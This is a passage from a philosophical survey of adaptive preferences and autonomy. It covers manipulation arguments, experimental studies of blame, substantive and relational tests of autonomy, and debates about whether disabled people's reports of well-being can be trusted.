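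Compatibilists have two main replies, and some use one for Plum and the other for Ernie. A hard-line reply accepts that the manipulated person is responsible. This sounds implausible for the first Plum, but Michael McKenna makes it less so by reversing Pereboom's argument. He says an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the fourth Plum is responsible, and if neighboring cases don't relevantly differ, she should be equally undecided about the first. McKenna defends this reply again in *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014). He has also pointed to real people such as converts and new parents, whom we don't usually treat as victims even though they change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled.

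A soft-line reply identifies a relevant difference between the cases, such as that Plum is someone else's tool, or that the button bypasses his capacities while ordinary causes work through them. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) takes a soft line on the first case alone, arguing that direct manipulation of Plum's brain stops him from acting intentionally at all. Pereboom's defenders can respond to each proposed difference by constructing a new case without it. For example, De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as gentle as Sally until a freak electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight. She is nobody's tool, but it is just as hard to blame her. A compatibilist can still say that the storm bypassed Natalie's capacities, but cannot explain Ernie's case that way.

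The storm also helps separate manipulation from determinism. If Natalie had a small chance of fainting before she decided, her decision would no longer be inevitable, but her values would still seem to have come from nowhere. Even someone who accepts Pereboom's conclusion about blame has reason to ask whether a preference grew out of a person's own reflection or replaced it. Beth's friends would want to know this whether or not determinism is true.

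### Experiments on manipulated agents

The arguments above begin from judgments about cases, and psychologists have tested what influences those judgments. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw (2015) tested whether a manipulator's intentions matter. They gave 78 American adults a story about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raid a small village on the country's border and kill people. In one version the government planned the raid; in the other it caused the shortage by accident. The workers know nothing of this, so their situation is the same in both versions. Participants nevertheless agreed less that the workers deserved blame when the government had planned the raid (average rating 4.35, against 5.32).

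A second study with 334 people kept the government's plan fixed. The workers received an average blame rating of 3.89 when they attacked the intended village and 4.27 when they attacked a different one, a small but statistically significant difference. Blame for the government was nearly identical (6.05 and 6.01), so participants weren't simply shifting blame between the two. In a further study, Phillips and Shaw found that the effect came from seeing the government as the cause of the workers' actions. The manipulators in these studies, however, changed people's circumstances, not their values.

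Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, come closer to Beth's case. In one of six stories, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The pill makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he kills the man across from him by knocking over the table. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut, the coffee splashes, and the businessman would rather kill than be scalded. The first experiment, with 480 participants, confirmed that people assign less responsibility to someone who has been fully manipulated. Six more experiments varied one feature at a time, including whether the first agent acted intentionally and foresaw the result. Responsibility fell most when the first agent bypassed the second person's mental states, roughly the feature Mele picked out, rather than getting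 the same result by altering his surroundings.

Murray and Lombrozo also describe a study by Adam Feltz of Pereboom's cases. People's ratings of Plum's freedom, responsibility and blame differed significantly across all four, and they excused him less when a brain tumor influenced him than when a person did. Ordinary opinion therefore favors the soft line, though Pereboom could reply that people would revise these judgments if they thought about how the cases differ.

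The reason people excuse manipulated agents is less clear. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2012) compared people's judgments of a man whom an evil scientist had indoctrinated to kill with their judgments of a man whose scientist never carried out the plan. He attributed the difference to the indoctrination distorting the first man's information and to the killing not expressing who he really was, both of which compatibilists can recognize as damage. In *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, Björnsson presented data suggesting that people instead excuse the man mostly because they think factors outside his control ultimately explain his action, as Pereboom would expect.

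None of these experiments addressed whether a manipulated person's preferences deserve respect. A manipulator's intention gives us someone else to blame, which may be why it affects how much we blame the victim. But Natalie's new values are as foreign to her old ones as Sally's are, and the values people pick up from a culture or software could be just as foreign, even if nobody intended to change them.

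### Children's first values

Nobody consents to their first values. In *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, Copp (2007) observes that we might have had no values at all without our culture, family and friends, so the influences that seem to threaten autonomy also make it possible. If a historical criterion rejected every value a person didn't choose, she would have no values left to guide her choices.

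Cyr uses this to argue against historical conditions. A child's first responsible actions come from a character that is entirely a matter of luck. If she can still be responsible, and manipulated adults are no worse off in the relevant way, they can be responsible too. He concludes that history affects how responsible a person is, but not whether she is responsible at all. Beth has less control over her new character than Ann has over hers, but she could gain more control by reflecting on it and reshaping it, as children gradually do. Similarly, Cyr thinks a cruel man who becomes kind through a sudden religious conversion deserves some credit for his first kind act, but less than someone who worked to become kind. If authority comes in degrees too, Beth's preferences might gain some over the years, though she would be reflecting on them with the values the dean chose.

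Mele thinks that manipulating even a child's values can affect whether the child is to blame. He imagines a nice little boy, Mickey, who is about to become responsible for what he does. Overnight, manipulators give him the values of a rascal, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. McKenna says of similar children that their starting values are dumb luck either way, so it can't matter how they got them. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey. Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behavior and adjusted it, which gave him a little control over what he valued, and the manipulators took that control away.

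Overnight manipulation is easy to condemn, but parents and schools shape children over years, and each of the three conditions draws the line between education and indoctrination in a different place.

On Mele's account, education engages a child's capacities as they develop, while indoctrination bypasses them and leaves her with values she can't give up. A family that teaches a girl to keep the Sabbath by giving her reasons and answering her objections is educating her, while one that makes her terrified of doubt is indoctrinating her. A two-year-old has few capacities to bypass, however, so in the earliest years the distinction depends mostly on whether she could later give the value up. That can't be the whole test, because a good upbringing may make cruelty unthinkable. Weimer's condition helps because it requires only that she be able to reconsider a value when she meets strong evidence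 against it.

Christman's original test works badly for small children, since a four-year-old may resist learning to share yet happily absorb the lesson that girls should serve their brothers. It makes more sense to ask whether the grown woman feels alienated from a value once she understands how her parents taught it, and whether they left her able to think clearly about this. For Fischer and Ravizza, children have to learn from what actually happens when they act to see themselves as agents whom others can fairly praise and blame. Indoctrination would interfere with that, or leave them unable to recognize certain reasons. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers look forward instead of back, asking whether early teaching leaves a child able to become a responsible agent. This test allows parents to instill values in a child too young to evaluate them.

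Suppose the deferential wife's parents patiently explained their beliefs about marriage, answered her questions and never frightened her. She could change her mind if someone gave her good evidence, and she feels no resentment when she remembers how they taught her. Nobody erased an earlier character. She passes Mele's test and Christman's, and she sees herself as responsible for her choices, as Fischer and Ravizza require. A critic who still objects to her deference must object to something other than how she was taught. McKenna suggests that, for children, the content of their first values matters rather than how they acquired them. He thinks some values are so objectionable that they impair a child's moral agency instead of enabling it. A belief that her own interests count for less than her husband's might be one of them.

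## Tests of content, self-respect and social standing

The deferential wife can pass even the historical tests if her parents taught her patiently and honestly, so some philosophers conclude that no test of process is enough. They use a substantive criterion, which concerns what a preference is for or the values a person must hold to be autonomous. Others use a relational criterion, which concerns a person's social standing and relations with other people.

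### Women who took contraceptive risks

In the early 1970s the sociologist Kristin Luker interviewed women at a California abortion clinic. They knew about contraception and hadn't set out to get pregnant, but had taken the risk anyway. In *Taking Chances* (1975) she argued that they had reasons for taking it and weren't simply careless. Getting the pill meant admitting to a doctor, and to themselves, that they planned to have sex. A pregnancy would prove that they were fertile, and might lead a boyfriend to propose. To a woman who saw things this way and thought pregnancy unlikely, going without contraception could seem a reasonable risk.

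In *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000), Natalie Stoljar argues that these women's decisions weren't autonomous, because they rested on oppressive norms the women had absorbed, such as that a decent woman doesn't plan for sex and that a woman shows her worth by bearing children. Yet some of the women could pass every procedural test. Such a woman may have thought about her reasons and approved of them, understood her own motives, and acted without being manipulated. Christman asks whether she would have resisted the process that gave her these norms. She probably wouldn't have, because she would judge the process by the same norms. Stoljar concludes that the fault must lie in the content of the norms.

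The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts a similar objection to Christman from Paul Benson. Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well at college and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have the right look. She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. She has believed for so long that her worth depends on her appearance that she would hardly have resisted coming to believe it.

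Both arguments rely on the intuition that these people aren't governing themselves, which a committed proceduralist can reject. Marilyn Friedman holds that a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of religious norms she really cares about can be autonomous, though less so than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. Among the women who took risks, Stoljar's argument also applies only to those who believed the norms themselves. A woman who avoids the doctor because her neighbors would gossip is responding to their norms, and her decision may be shrewd. An interviewer could easily confuse the two kinds of case.

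### Strong and weak substantive tests

On a strong substantive test, preferences for certain things, such as slavery or subservience, can't be autonomous, however the person came by them. Like Superson, Susan Babbitt thinks a desire for subservience can survive full information. In her view, the deferential wife would go on choosing deference because servility is part of who she takes herself to be. Babbitt thinks the wife's preference is still not autonomous, since it goes against her real interests. She also thinks the wife would need something like a conversion before she could choose differently.

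Enoch replies that any preference could be autonomous in some setting. He imagines a woman who goes hungry to benefit her husband, out of a love she fully identifies with, in a society where nobody expects this of wives. Her choice may be unwise, but it is hard to deny that it is her own. A defender of the strong test could say that she is generous rather than servile. That seems right, but then the difference between her and a woman who goes hungry out of duty lies in their reasons or circumstances, not in what they prefer.

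Susan Wolf applies the requirement to a person's abilities instead of their preferences. Her example is JoJo, whose father, a sadistic dictator, raised him to share his values. Wolf holds that JoJo isn't free or responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. Someone who can tell right from wrong can still choose badly, so her requirement doesn't rule out any particular preference. But JoJo's cruelty may be thoroughly his own even if he isn't fully to blame for it.

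Weak substantive tests also leave people free to want anything, but require them to have a certain attitude toward themselves. Benson describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor she trusts, treats her outbursts as a sign of mental illness. She comes to agree with him, for reasons that the medical establishment accepts, and loses confidence in her judgment. She can still reason perfectly well, but she no longer feels competent and worthy to answer for her conduct by standards that she thinks others may fairly apply to her. Benson thinks this loss makes her less autonomous. Carolyn McLeod makes a similar claim about self-trust, using the example of a woman who miscarries at six weeks. People tell such women that the miscarriage was a blessing in disguise, and she comes to doubt that her grief makes sense. McLeod also requires that self-trust be justified, so someone who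 greatly overrates her competence fails the test too.

Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, stresses that his test requires little. A person need not think of herself as everyone's equal, and her relationships need not be ideal. The student can therefore pass it, because she accepts the fashion industry's standards, thinks others may fairly hold her to them, and feels able to answer for herself in those terms. Benson's test is better at identifying people whom oppression has demoralized than people who have accepted its standards.

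### Being ready to answer for oneself

Feminist philosophers use "relational autonomy" for accounts of autonomy that treat people as essentially social. Some are causal accounts, which hold that good relationships help a person develop the abilities she needs to be autonomous and that bad ones can damage those abilities. Procedural theorists can easily accept this. Others are constitutive accounts, which hold that certain relations to other people are part of what autonomy is.

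Andrea Westlund defends a constitutive account of autonomy that puts no limits on what a person may value. On her account, an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable for the commitments she acts on when others challenge them. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, and counts only one of them as autonomous, the one who is ready to hear criticism and respond to it even if it never convinces her. A deeply deferential wife would not be autonomous, because she would hear any challenge as addressed through her to her husband and could only repeat his reasons.

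John Christman objected that a programmed machine could ask a person all the right questions, so her relations with other people may not matter in themselves. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, answered that being able to sort through reasons isn't enough. The deeply deferential wife may be able to construct arguments as well as anyone, but she doesn't think she owes anybody an answer of her own, and owing someone an answer is a relation between people.

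Stoljar raised a more practical problem. People learn to answer challenges through education and open debate, so a girl kept out of school may never acquire the disposition to answer them, and a woman whom nobody challenges has no chance to use it. Westlund accepts that such a woman's life may be deeply marked by oppression, but she still distinguishes someone who has never had to answer from someone who wouldn't answer if asked. She adds that most of us hold some values that nobody has questioned. Stoljar later argued in *Answerability* (2018) that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. This seems plausible for the student, who might defend her beauty treatments ably. But if she also took her critics seriously and might change her mind, it is less clear what more she would need to be autonomous.

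### Choosing subjection and living in it

Oshana (1998), in *Personal Autonomy and Society*, argues that autonomy doesn't depend only on a person's psychology. She later gave the example of a woman living under the Taliban who has embraced extreme dependence out of religious devotion. The woman isn't allowed to earn her own living, has no legal custody of her children or say in their schooling, and can travel only with a male relative and with permission. Any show of independence would bring swift and harsh punishment. Oshana holds that the woman isn't autonomous even if she endorses all of this, because autonomy means having real power over the important matters in one's life. She counts a newly released prisoner who wants to return to prison as autonomous, provided he is rational, because he now has that power. Oshana says much the same about the deferential wife, whose problem is that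 she is subservient, not that she wants to be.

Suppose a woman joined the community at thirty, after years of living on her own, and understood exactly what she was giving up. Saying that she lacks autonomy may seem to insult her, since her choice to join could have been fully autonomous. Philosophers call this local autonomy, because it belongs to a particular choice or preference. Global autonomy belongs to a person's life over a period of time, and she has lacked it since the day she joined. She can lack it without ever regretting her decision, because other people would still control her life if she did.

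Her decision to join therefore deserved the same respect as any other autonomous choice. As Friedman points out, she may have cared about other things more than her own future autonomy. Ten years later her contentment may still be sincere, but nobody can find out whether she would stay if she were free to leave. Her original consent also doesn't obviously give anyone the right to keep her there. By the same reasoning, we can't use Oshana's test to decide how much weight to give a particular preference, because even a slave can have autonomous preferences about many things.

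Christman objects that Oshana builds an egalitarian ideal into her account of autonomy, so that people who reject the ideal can't count as autonomous. Diana Meyers adds that some women thrive on defying an oppressive regime. Oshana could agree that these women have remarkable minds but still say they are fighting for control over their lives that they don't yet have.

*Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* notes that Oshana and Westlund reach conflicting conclusions about the same devout woman. Catriona Mackenzie offers a way to reconcile them by dividing autonomy into three parts: the opportunity to carry out important decisions, the skills to make them, and a view of oneself as entitled to make them. The woman may lack the opportunity but have the other two.

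### Preferences that injustice causes

Enoch proposes that a preference loses autonomy when injustice toward the person plays the right part in causing it. For example, a woman raised among people who routinely violate her rights comes to prefer eating too little so that her husband can eat more than he needs. Enoch thinks her endorsement of this preference at every level makes no difference, since it may only show how deep the oppression goes. She would pass purely psychological tests for inner conflict because she has none. A content test would be based on the self-starvation itself, but Enoch thinks the same preference could have been autonomous if she had formed it in a just society. Even the fox in Aesop's fable could fail Enoch's test if someone had wrongfully moved the grapes out of reach.

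The more serious an injustice is and the more it contributes to a preference, the less autonomous that preference is. The person can regain autonomy by making the preference her own, perhaps by endorsing it once she understands how it arose, as long as injustice hasn't shaped the endorsement too.

It is hard to say what "the right part" means. Suppose a kidnapper locks a man up for years in a room with a piano and little else. The man comes to love playing and keeps playing after his release. Enoch thinks this love is autonomous, because the wrongness of the captivity had nothing to do with it, but admits he can't state a general rule.

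Pettigrew (2024) describes a case that is harder to dismiss in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* A gay man in a homophobic society prefers to solve his problems alone. Since he can't defeat the police and his employers by himself, he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to prefer collective action, even to winning on his own. Oppression directly caused the change, yet it would be odd to say the new preference isn't his. Enoch could answer that the activist has made it his own, but that answer makes the man's history matter less than what he has done with it.

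Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. A society might raise women to be fairly altruistic and men to be fairly self-centered, then give each the roles they want. Whether that society is oppressive depends partly on whether these preferences are adaptive in a bad way, but for Enoch that depends on whether the society is oppressive. The circularity matters little when we can recognize an injustice without considering anyone's preferences, as we can with beatings or keeping girls out of school. It is a real problem in gentler cases, including the deferential wife with the patient parents, where we would first need a theory of justice to determine whether her parents wronged her.

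In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew looks at how unjust pressure produces a preference. Someone might become extremely altruistic because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. If she then offers a guest an ornament, Pettigrew thinks it is somewhat wrong for the guest to take it. Holt never wanted children but has one to escape social penalties and a partner's pressure. While looking after the child, Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull as a way of growing close. Pettigrew thinks Holt can fully consent to a second child, because this change came from paying attention to what looking after a child is like, which left Holt room to decide. The altruist had little room because any other preference risked punishment.

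This also explains the captive pianist better than Enoch does, because the pianist too came to love something by spending time with it. But attention may not be as independent of pressure as Pettigrew needs it to be. Holt can't give the child back, so has a strong motive to find the games rewarding. Elster would ask how much of the change came from the child and how much from having no alternative.

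### Bad choices and borrowed ones

Uma Narayan describes Sufi women in India who live in partial seclusion and veil in public. They know that this restricts their education and makes them depend on men, but they value the propriety and standing it gives them. Narayan warns against treating such women as dupes. She counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or literal coercion. Saying instead that the women's preference isn't their own makes it easier to discount what they say about their lives, as Khader warned. Critics also object that substantive tests confuse governing oneself with choosing rightly.

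The second complaint is serious for strong tests. If subservience is bad for the deferential wife, we can say so without adding that her wish for it is not her own. Khader does this when she defines adaptive preferences by their effect on flourishing. The complaint is weaker against Benson, Westlund, Oshana and Enoch, who all accept that people can choose badly and still be autonomous.

James Rocha, writing in the same symposium as Benson, defends substantive tests against the first complaint. He proposes that we owe respect to anyone capable of autonomy, whether or not she has achieved it. He concludes that we should reason with a woman who has absorbed sexist values rather than coerce her, because coercion wouldn't make her autonomous. He adds that such women don't see themselves as harmed, so it is hard to describe what oppression has done to them unless we can say it has taken away some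 of their control over their lives.

Enoch's test applies only if injustice has changed what a person would want even with better options. A woman in a polygamous Mormon community may become a man's third wife because her other options are worse. Her preference is then entirely her own, and taking the option away would only add to the wrong done to her. She has agreed to marry rather than stay single, but not to having only those choices. Enoch admits that outsiders will find it very hard to tell cases like hers from those his test covers.

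These replies do more to protect people from force than from having their views ignored. A government could leave the Sufi women entirely free and still dismiss their views on marriage law as products of oppression. Meyers describes a more promising approach in communities that practice genital cutting, where some education programs ask women to imagine the lives of women elsewhere who share their religion. The women then have more to reason with and can reach their own conclusions.

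The table applies these tests to the music lover, the deferential wife, and Beth, whom the dean's brainwashers made as devoted to philosophy as Ann. Passing a test doesn't guarantee autonomy, since most of the tests cover only one requirement for it. Only Enoch's test clearly identifies what is wrong in Beth's case.

| Test | Music lover who now prefers philosophy | Contented deferential wife | Beth after the brainwashing |
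|---|---|---|---|
| Strong content test | Passes | Fails, because she prefers subservience | Passes, because long hours of philosophy are not servile |
| Self-worth (Benson) | Passes, unless failure has destroyed her confidence | Unclear: she is proud of her role but may not feel worthy to direct her own life | Passes |
| Answerability (Westlund) | Passes if she will answer for her change of mind | Fails if she can only repeat her husband's reasons | Passes if she takes criticism of her new hours seriously |
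| Social standing (Oshana) | Passes | Fails for as long as her husband runs her life | Passes if nobody controls her life now |
| Unjust causes (Enoch) | Passes, unless someone lied about her talent | Fails to the extent that injustice toward her shaped her deference | Fails, unless she later makes the values her own |

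## Defenses of adaptive preferences and the overgeneralization problem

The music lover who turned to philosophy passes most tests of content and social standing. A cruder test, which asked only whether her preference had adapted to what she could get, would condemn her. It would condemn nearly everyone else too. People lose interest in careers they have no talent for, grow fond of the towns they can afford to live in, and at fifty no longer want what they wanted at twenty. The overgeneralization problem is the objection that a test for suspect preferences also condemns many ordinary and sensible ones. It applies to any such test in the same way:

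1. According to the test, a preference lacks authority if it has a certain feature.
2. Many ordinary preferences have that feature.
3. Those preferences do not lack authority.
4. So the feature alone cannot deprive a preference of authority.

Most philosophers look for a narrower feature rather than deny the third claim and conclude that most preferences deserve little weight. If they accepted that conclusion, the test would no longer distinguish the preferences of the oppressed from other people's, which was the reason for having it.

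### Three tests that catch too much

Elster's narrower feature is that adaptation happens unconsciously. Nussbaum replied that much sensible adjustment is unconscious too. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Begon (2015) recounts Nussbaum's example of a child who dreams of being the best opera singer or basketball player in the world and grows up to want something more modest. Few such children consciously decide to change their ambitions, and nobody distrusts their career plans as adults for that reason.

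The test also treats alike some preferences that we would want to treat differently. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon compares two women who have never thought about genital cutting, one who wants to undergo it and one who doesn't. If a lack of reflection made a preference untrustworthy, we would have to distrust both women's preferences. Sen's hopeless beggar, who works hard to suppress his misery so that he can get through the day, passes the test because he knows what he is doing.

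Having few options doesn't seem to be enough to make a preference suspect, since everyone's options are limited. There is nothing wrong with someone who loves the hills because she grew up far from the sea. If only severe limits count, we have to say what makes a limit severe. Lacking access to a doctor is more serious than lacking access to the sea, but it is hard to explain why without saying which options people ought to have.

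Nussbaum holds that a change of preference is a problem only if the person comes to want something she shouldn't. She discusses videos that SEWA, an organization of self-employed women in India, made to show women how many options they had. She argues that we approve of the videos because they encourage self-respect and economic independence, and that we wouldn't call it progress if they had taught women to hide in the house.

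The disappointed opera singer passes this test, but the test has its own overgeneralization problem. Begon compares someone who joins a religious order after considering other lives with a woman in a patriarchal society who has never had any comforts and says she doesn't want them. Both want the same austere life, so if we judge preferences by their content, we must reject both or neither. Begon also finds Nussbaum's method circular. Nussbaum wants people with reliable preferences to help decide which capabilities belong on her list, but she counts a preference as reliable only if it favors what is on the list.

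### Endorsing what one has settled for

Donald Bruckner accepts that adaptation is pervasive but thinks it is usually harmless. He argues that our ordinary preferences give us reasons to pursue what we prefer, though other considerations can defeat them. Preferences in general respond to past choices and available options, and we don't normally think this cancels the reasons they give us. So an adaptive preference should get the same presumption in its favor as any other. Bruckner thinks it loses that presumption if the person would not endorse it on reflection.

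Take the man who failed to get a promotion and then found he no longer wanted it. If he thinks this over and is content to spend his evenings with his children, Bruckner would say he has good reason to go on doing so. If he sees that he still envies everyone who was promoted, he may decide that his indifference deserves little weight. No outsider has to inspect his unconscious or consult a list of goods. Bruckner also rejects the complaint that people who aim far below their talents are wasting their lives.

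It is hard to say how much reflection Bruckner's account requires. He concedes that a person can reflectively endorse irrational preferences, such as circular ones, and that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

A more serious worry is that the endorsement may itself have adapted, as the deferential wife's approval of her deference probably has. Bruckner's defenders can reply that this charge also overgeneralizes, since the critic's own standards were shaped by her circumstances too. This reply works against a critic who knows nothing about the wife except her upbringing, but it is weak against one who has noticed that the wife defends her marriage only when her husband is in the room, or that women like her tend to change their minds after a year of earning their own money. The critic needs evidence of this kind, and in many real cases she could get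 it.

Even an untainted endorsement shows only that a person has reason to pursue what she now prefers. Sen's point about contentment still applies, because a woman can endorse her modest aims while underfed.

### Trade-offs and bargains

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) doubts that most of the women in this literature have adaptive preferences. She distinguishes desire, which she thinks critics like Nussbaum understand as a felt craving, from preference, a disposition to choose one thing over another given the relevant information. A dieter may lose her craving for bread and cheese but still prefer them to vegetables and tofu, because she would eat them if they didn't make her gain weight. In the same sense, the fox in the sour grapes fable preferred the grapes all along.

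Baber reconstructs how Vasanti, who stayed for years with a violent husband, ranked her options. She put a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second, and destitution last. She believed, reasonably but wrongly, that the first was impossible. When she found that her family would take her in, she left. If well-being consists in satisfying preferences, she was badly off before she left because she preferred another life to the one she had, whether or not she longed for it.

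Baber applies the same reasoning to surveys in which women say that a husband is sometimes justified in beating his wife. In Nigeria the share of women who agreed fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39 to 10 percent over a similar period. She suspects that many of the women were reporting the local rules, not their own values, and began to distinguish the two once they learned how people live elsewhere. Education and household wealth were the best predictors of rejecting wife-beating, which fits her suggestion, but the figures would fit a change in the women's values just as well.

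That ambiguity affects Baber's whole argument. If a preference is whatever a person would choose with enough information, then being content can never show that people prefer what they have. When someone later takes a better option, Baber can say they wanted it all along, but they might equally have come to want it because it was now available, which is how Elster describes adaptation. The sixteen-year-olds in Tania Burchardt's British study are harder for Baber to explain, since those from deprived homes could stay in education and often didn't. Perhaps their families needed the wages. Someone could test this by replacing those wages and seeing whether the teenagers stayed.

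Uma Narayan's account of the veiled Sufi women leaves more room for what women value in the lives they have. She describes them as bargaining with patriarchal constraints, because what they want comes bundled with what they don't, and they lack the power to separate the two. She thinks outsiders who avoid treating such a woman as a dupe can make the opposite mistake of seeing her as a prisoner who complies only because others force her to.

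This convincingly describes how many people live with rules they did not make, but it doesn't exclude adaptation. As in Sen's model of the household, a woman may negotiate as shrewdly as anyone and still do badly because she puts little value on her own share. To find out whether this has happened, one would need to ask which parts of the bundle she would drop if she could, and whether she thinks she is entitled to drop them.

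### Whether adaptation is ever the fault

Dorsey's claim in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* goes further. He argues that adaptation does not explain what is wrong with a preference, which would hold even if adaptive preferences were common and bad. Two imaginary sisters can illustrate this. Both prefer serving their brother to any other life. The elder came to want this because she had no prospect of anything else, while the younger has wanted it since a childhood fever, though she had plenty of choices. If the elder's preference is bad for her because it is servile, so is the younger's, even though it did not arise by adaptation. The music lover's preference did adapt, but nothing seems wrong with it. Adaptation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the fault.

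An opponent could answer that a feature may matter only in combination with others. Khader's definition combines content and origin, and on her view the elder sister has a problem that the younger lacks, because deprivation made her what she is. If both sisters are equally badly off, the origin doesn't seem to make the elder's life any worse, but it does help settle who should do what about it. Someone may owe the elder sister an apology, an education and a way out, whereas nobody wronged the younger.

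Adaptation can also be a useful warning sign even if it isn't itself the problem. If poor women in a district say they are satisfied with very little, the match between their wants and their prospects is a reason to find out whether they know about the alternatives and what would happen to them if they complained. Dorsey can accept this, because the problem in each case is something other than adaptation, such as ignorance or fear.

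### Disability and reported well-being

Disability is a good test of these arguments because researchers have asked many disabled people how their lives are going and others often disbelieve the answers. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54.3 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. They named this the disability paradox, since most outsiders would have expected much worse. In a 1994 study by Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues, 92 percent of people with severe spinal cord injuries said they were glad to be alive, while only 18 percent of emergency staff imagined they themselves would be glad in that condition.

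The evidence doesn't support some scholars' inference that disabled people are as satisfied with their lives as everyone else. Hiller (2023), in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*, reviewed the research and found significantly lower average well-being among disabled people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), he found the gap much larger for certain disabilities and thought that prejudice and discrimination could not account for all of it. He also found strong support for the claim that most disabled people lead good lives. Richard Lucas (2007) followed 951 people in Germany and Britain who became disabled. Their reported well-being fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the following years.

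Lucas's result counts against the view that disability makes no difference, at least for people who become disabled as adults. It also counts against dismissing the reports as adaptation, because people who automatically adjusted to whatever happened to them would not keep reporting a loss for years.

In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Elizabeth Barnes (2009) argues against dismissing disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. If we could do that, we could also dismiss the satisfaction of a gay person who is happy to be gay, or of a woman who is happy to be a woman in a society that favors men. She also thinks the dismissal begs the question. On Nussbaum's account, we can call a preference adaptive only if its object is worse than the alternatives. The sceptic therefore has to assume that a disabled life is worse, which is the point in dispute, in order to reject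 the testimony against it. In later work, Barnes adds that dismissing such testimony can be a testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice.

In *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) offers the sceptic a reply to the charge of overgeneralizing. The sceptic doesn't believe there is anything bad about being gay, so she has no reason to explain away a gay person's happiness. Others could misuse her reasoning, but that doesn't show that she is misusing it. Barnes can point out that majorities have been badly wrong about the lives of minorities before. Marsh answers that this argument overgeneralizes too, since it would also require us to believe a hermit who has no capacity for friendship and says that his life is simply different.

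Marsh is right that the parallel cases don't refute the sceptic. But on his defense, appealing to adaptation adds very little to her case. She distrusts the disabled person and not the gay person because she already thinks disability is bad, so her case depends entirely on her grounds for thinking so. One possible argument, which Crawley defends in *Disability, Options and Well-Being*, is that disability harms people by reducing their valuable options. Critics reply that someone with fewer options may have equally good prospects. But the argument doesn't rely on any claim that disabled people are confused about their own lives.

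How much the testimony can establish depends on what the person is claiming. Marsh separates three things she might say: that she values being disabled, that her disability doesn't make her worse off, and that disabled people in general are no worse off than others. She is a very good authority on the first. Her experience is a more limited guide to the second, because a woman blind from birth has never compared blindness with sight. (Sighted people who are sure they would be miserable if they were blind have the same limitation.) The third needs statistics, and disabled people disagree about it. Marsh cites a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralyzed, in which 58 percent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Yet 47 of the 65 people who rated their lives said they were happy. These answers are compatible, since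 a person can enjoy her life and still not want to be resuscitated. But only about half of the people the researchers contacted replied, so neither figure is very reliable.

Marsh ultimately favors trusting disabled people's reports that they are happy. The psychological processes that are said to mislead them operate in everyone, and about 80 percent of us have a bias toward optimism. So anyone who discounts a wheelchair user's happiness because of adaptation should be prepared to discount their own happiness too.

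### Adapted preferences and narrower concepts

Mitchell, in *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences*, distinguishes two ideas that the dismissal conflates. An adapted preference is one that has changed as a person got used to her circumstances. It is adaptive, in the critical sense, if the way it changed gives us a reason to distrust it. The evidence shows at most that many disabled people's preferences are adapted. Whether they are also adaptive depends on how they changed. According to the encyclopedia entry, newly disabled people learn skills, revise their goals, compare themselves with different people and get used to discomfort. A man who has learned to cook and travel from a wheelchair has a better life than he had in his first month, and his higher rating of it is accurate. If he has only stopped comparing himself with his old climbing partners, his rating may have risen without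 much else improving. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, similarly argues that neither an autonomy-based nor a well-being-based account of adaptive preferences supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their lives.

Begon thinks we should keep the concept but split it in two. A preference is well-being adaptive if it is a poor guide to a person's own interests, usually because she formed it irrationally. It is justice adaptive if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. The fox's preference is only well-being adaptive, since he would be better off wanting and getting the grapes but has no right to them. Sen's widow may go hungry so that her children can eat and look after her later. That can be entirely rational, so her preference need not be well-being adaptive. It is still justice adaptive, because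 it would be absurd to cite it as evidence that widows need less food. A hostage's preference not to be free is adaptive in both ways.

To identify justice adaptive preferences, Begon asks whether the person had the central capabilities, up to a minimum level, when she formed the preference. She doesn't have to value them. This avoids the circularity in Nussbaum's account, because a woman who has had the chance of economic independence and rejects it still gets a say in whether it belongs on the list of central capabilities. The minimum also changes with what people can reasonably expect. A sixteenth-century widow might have been just as hungry as Sen's widow without her preference being justice adaptive, because she was not yet owed better health.

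On this test, most disabled people's preferences count in full. Begon argues that deaf and blind people can use their senses, imagine and reason, and that they lose central capabilities mainly because others have designed schools and workplaces without them in mind. But she thinks conditions like chronic pain and severe paralysis remove central capabilities in any society. People who prefer their lives with these conditions would have no say in whether the missing capability is essential, though she insists that this does not mean they are irrational.

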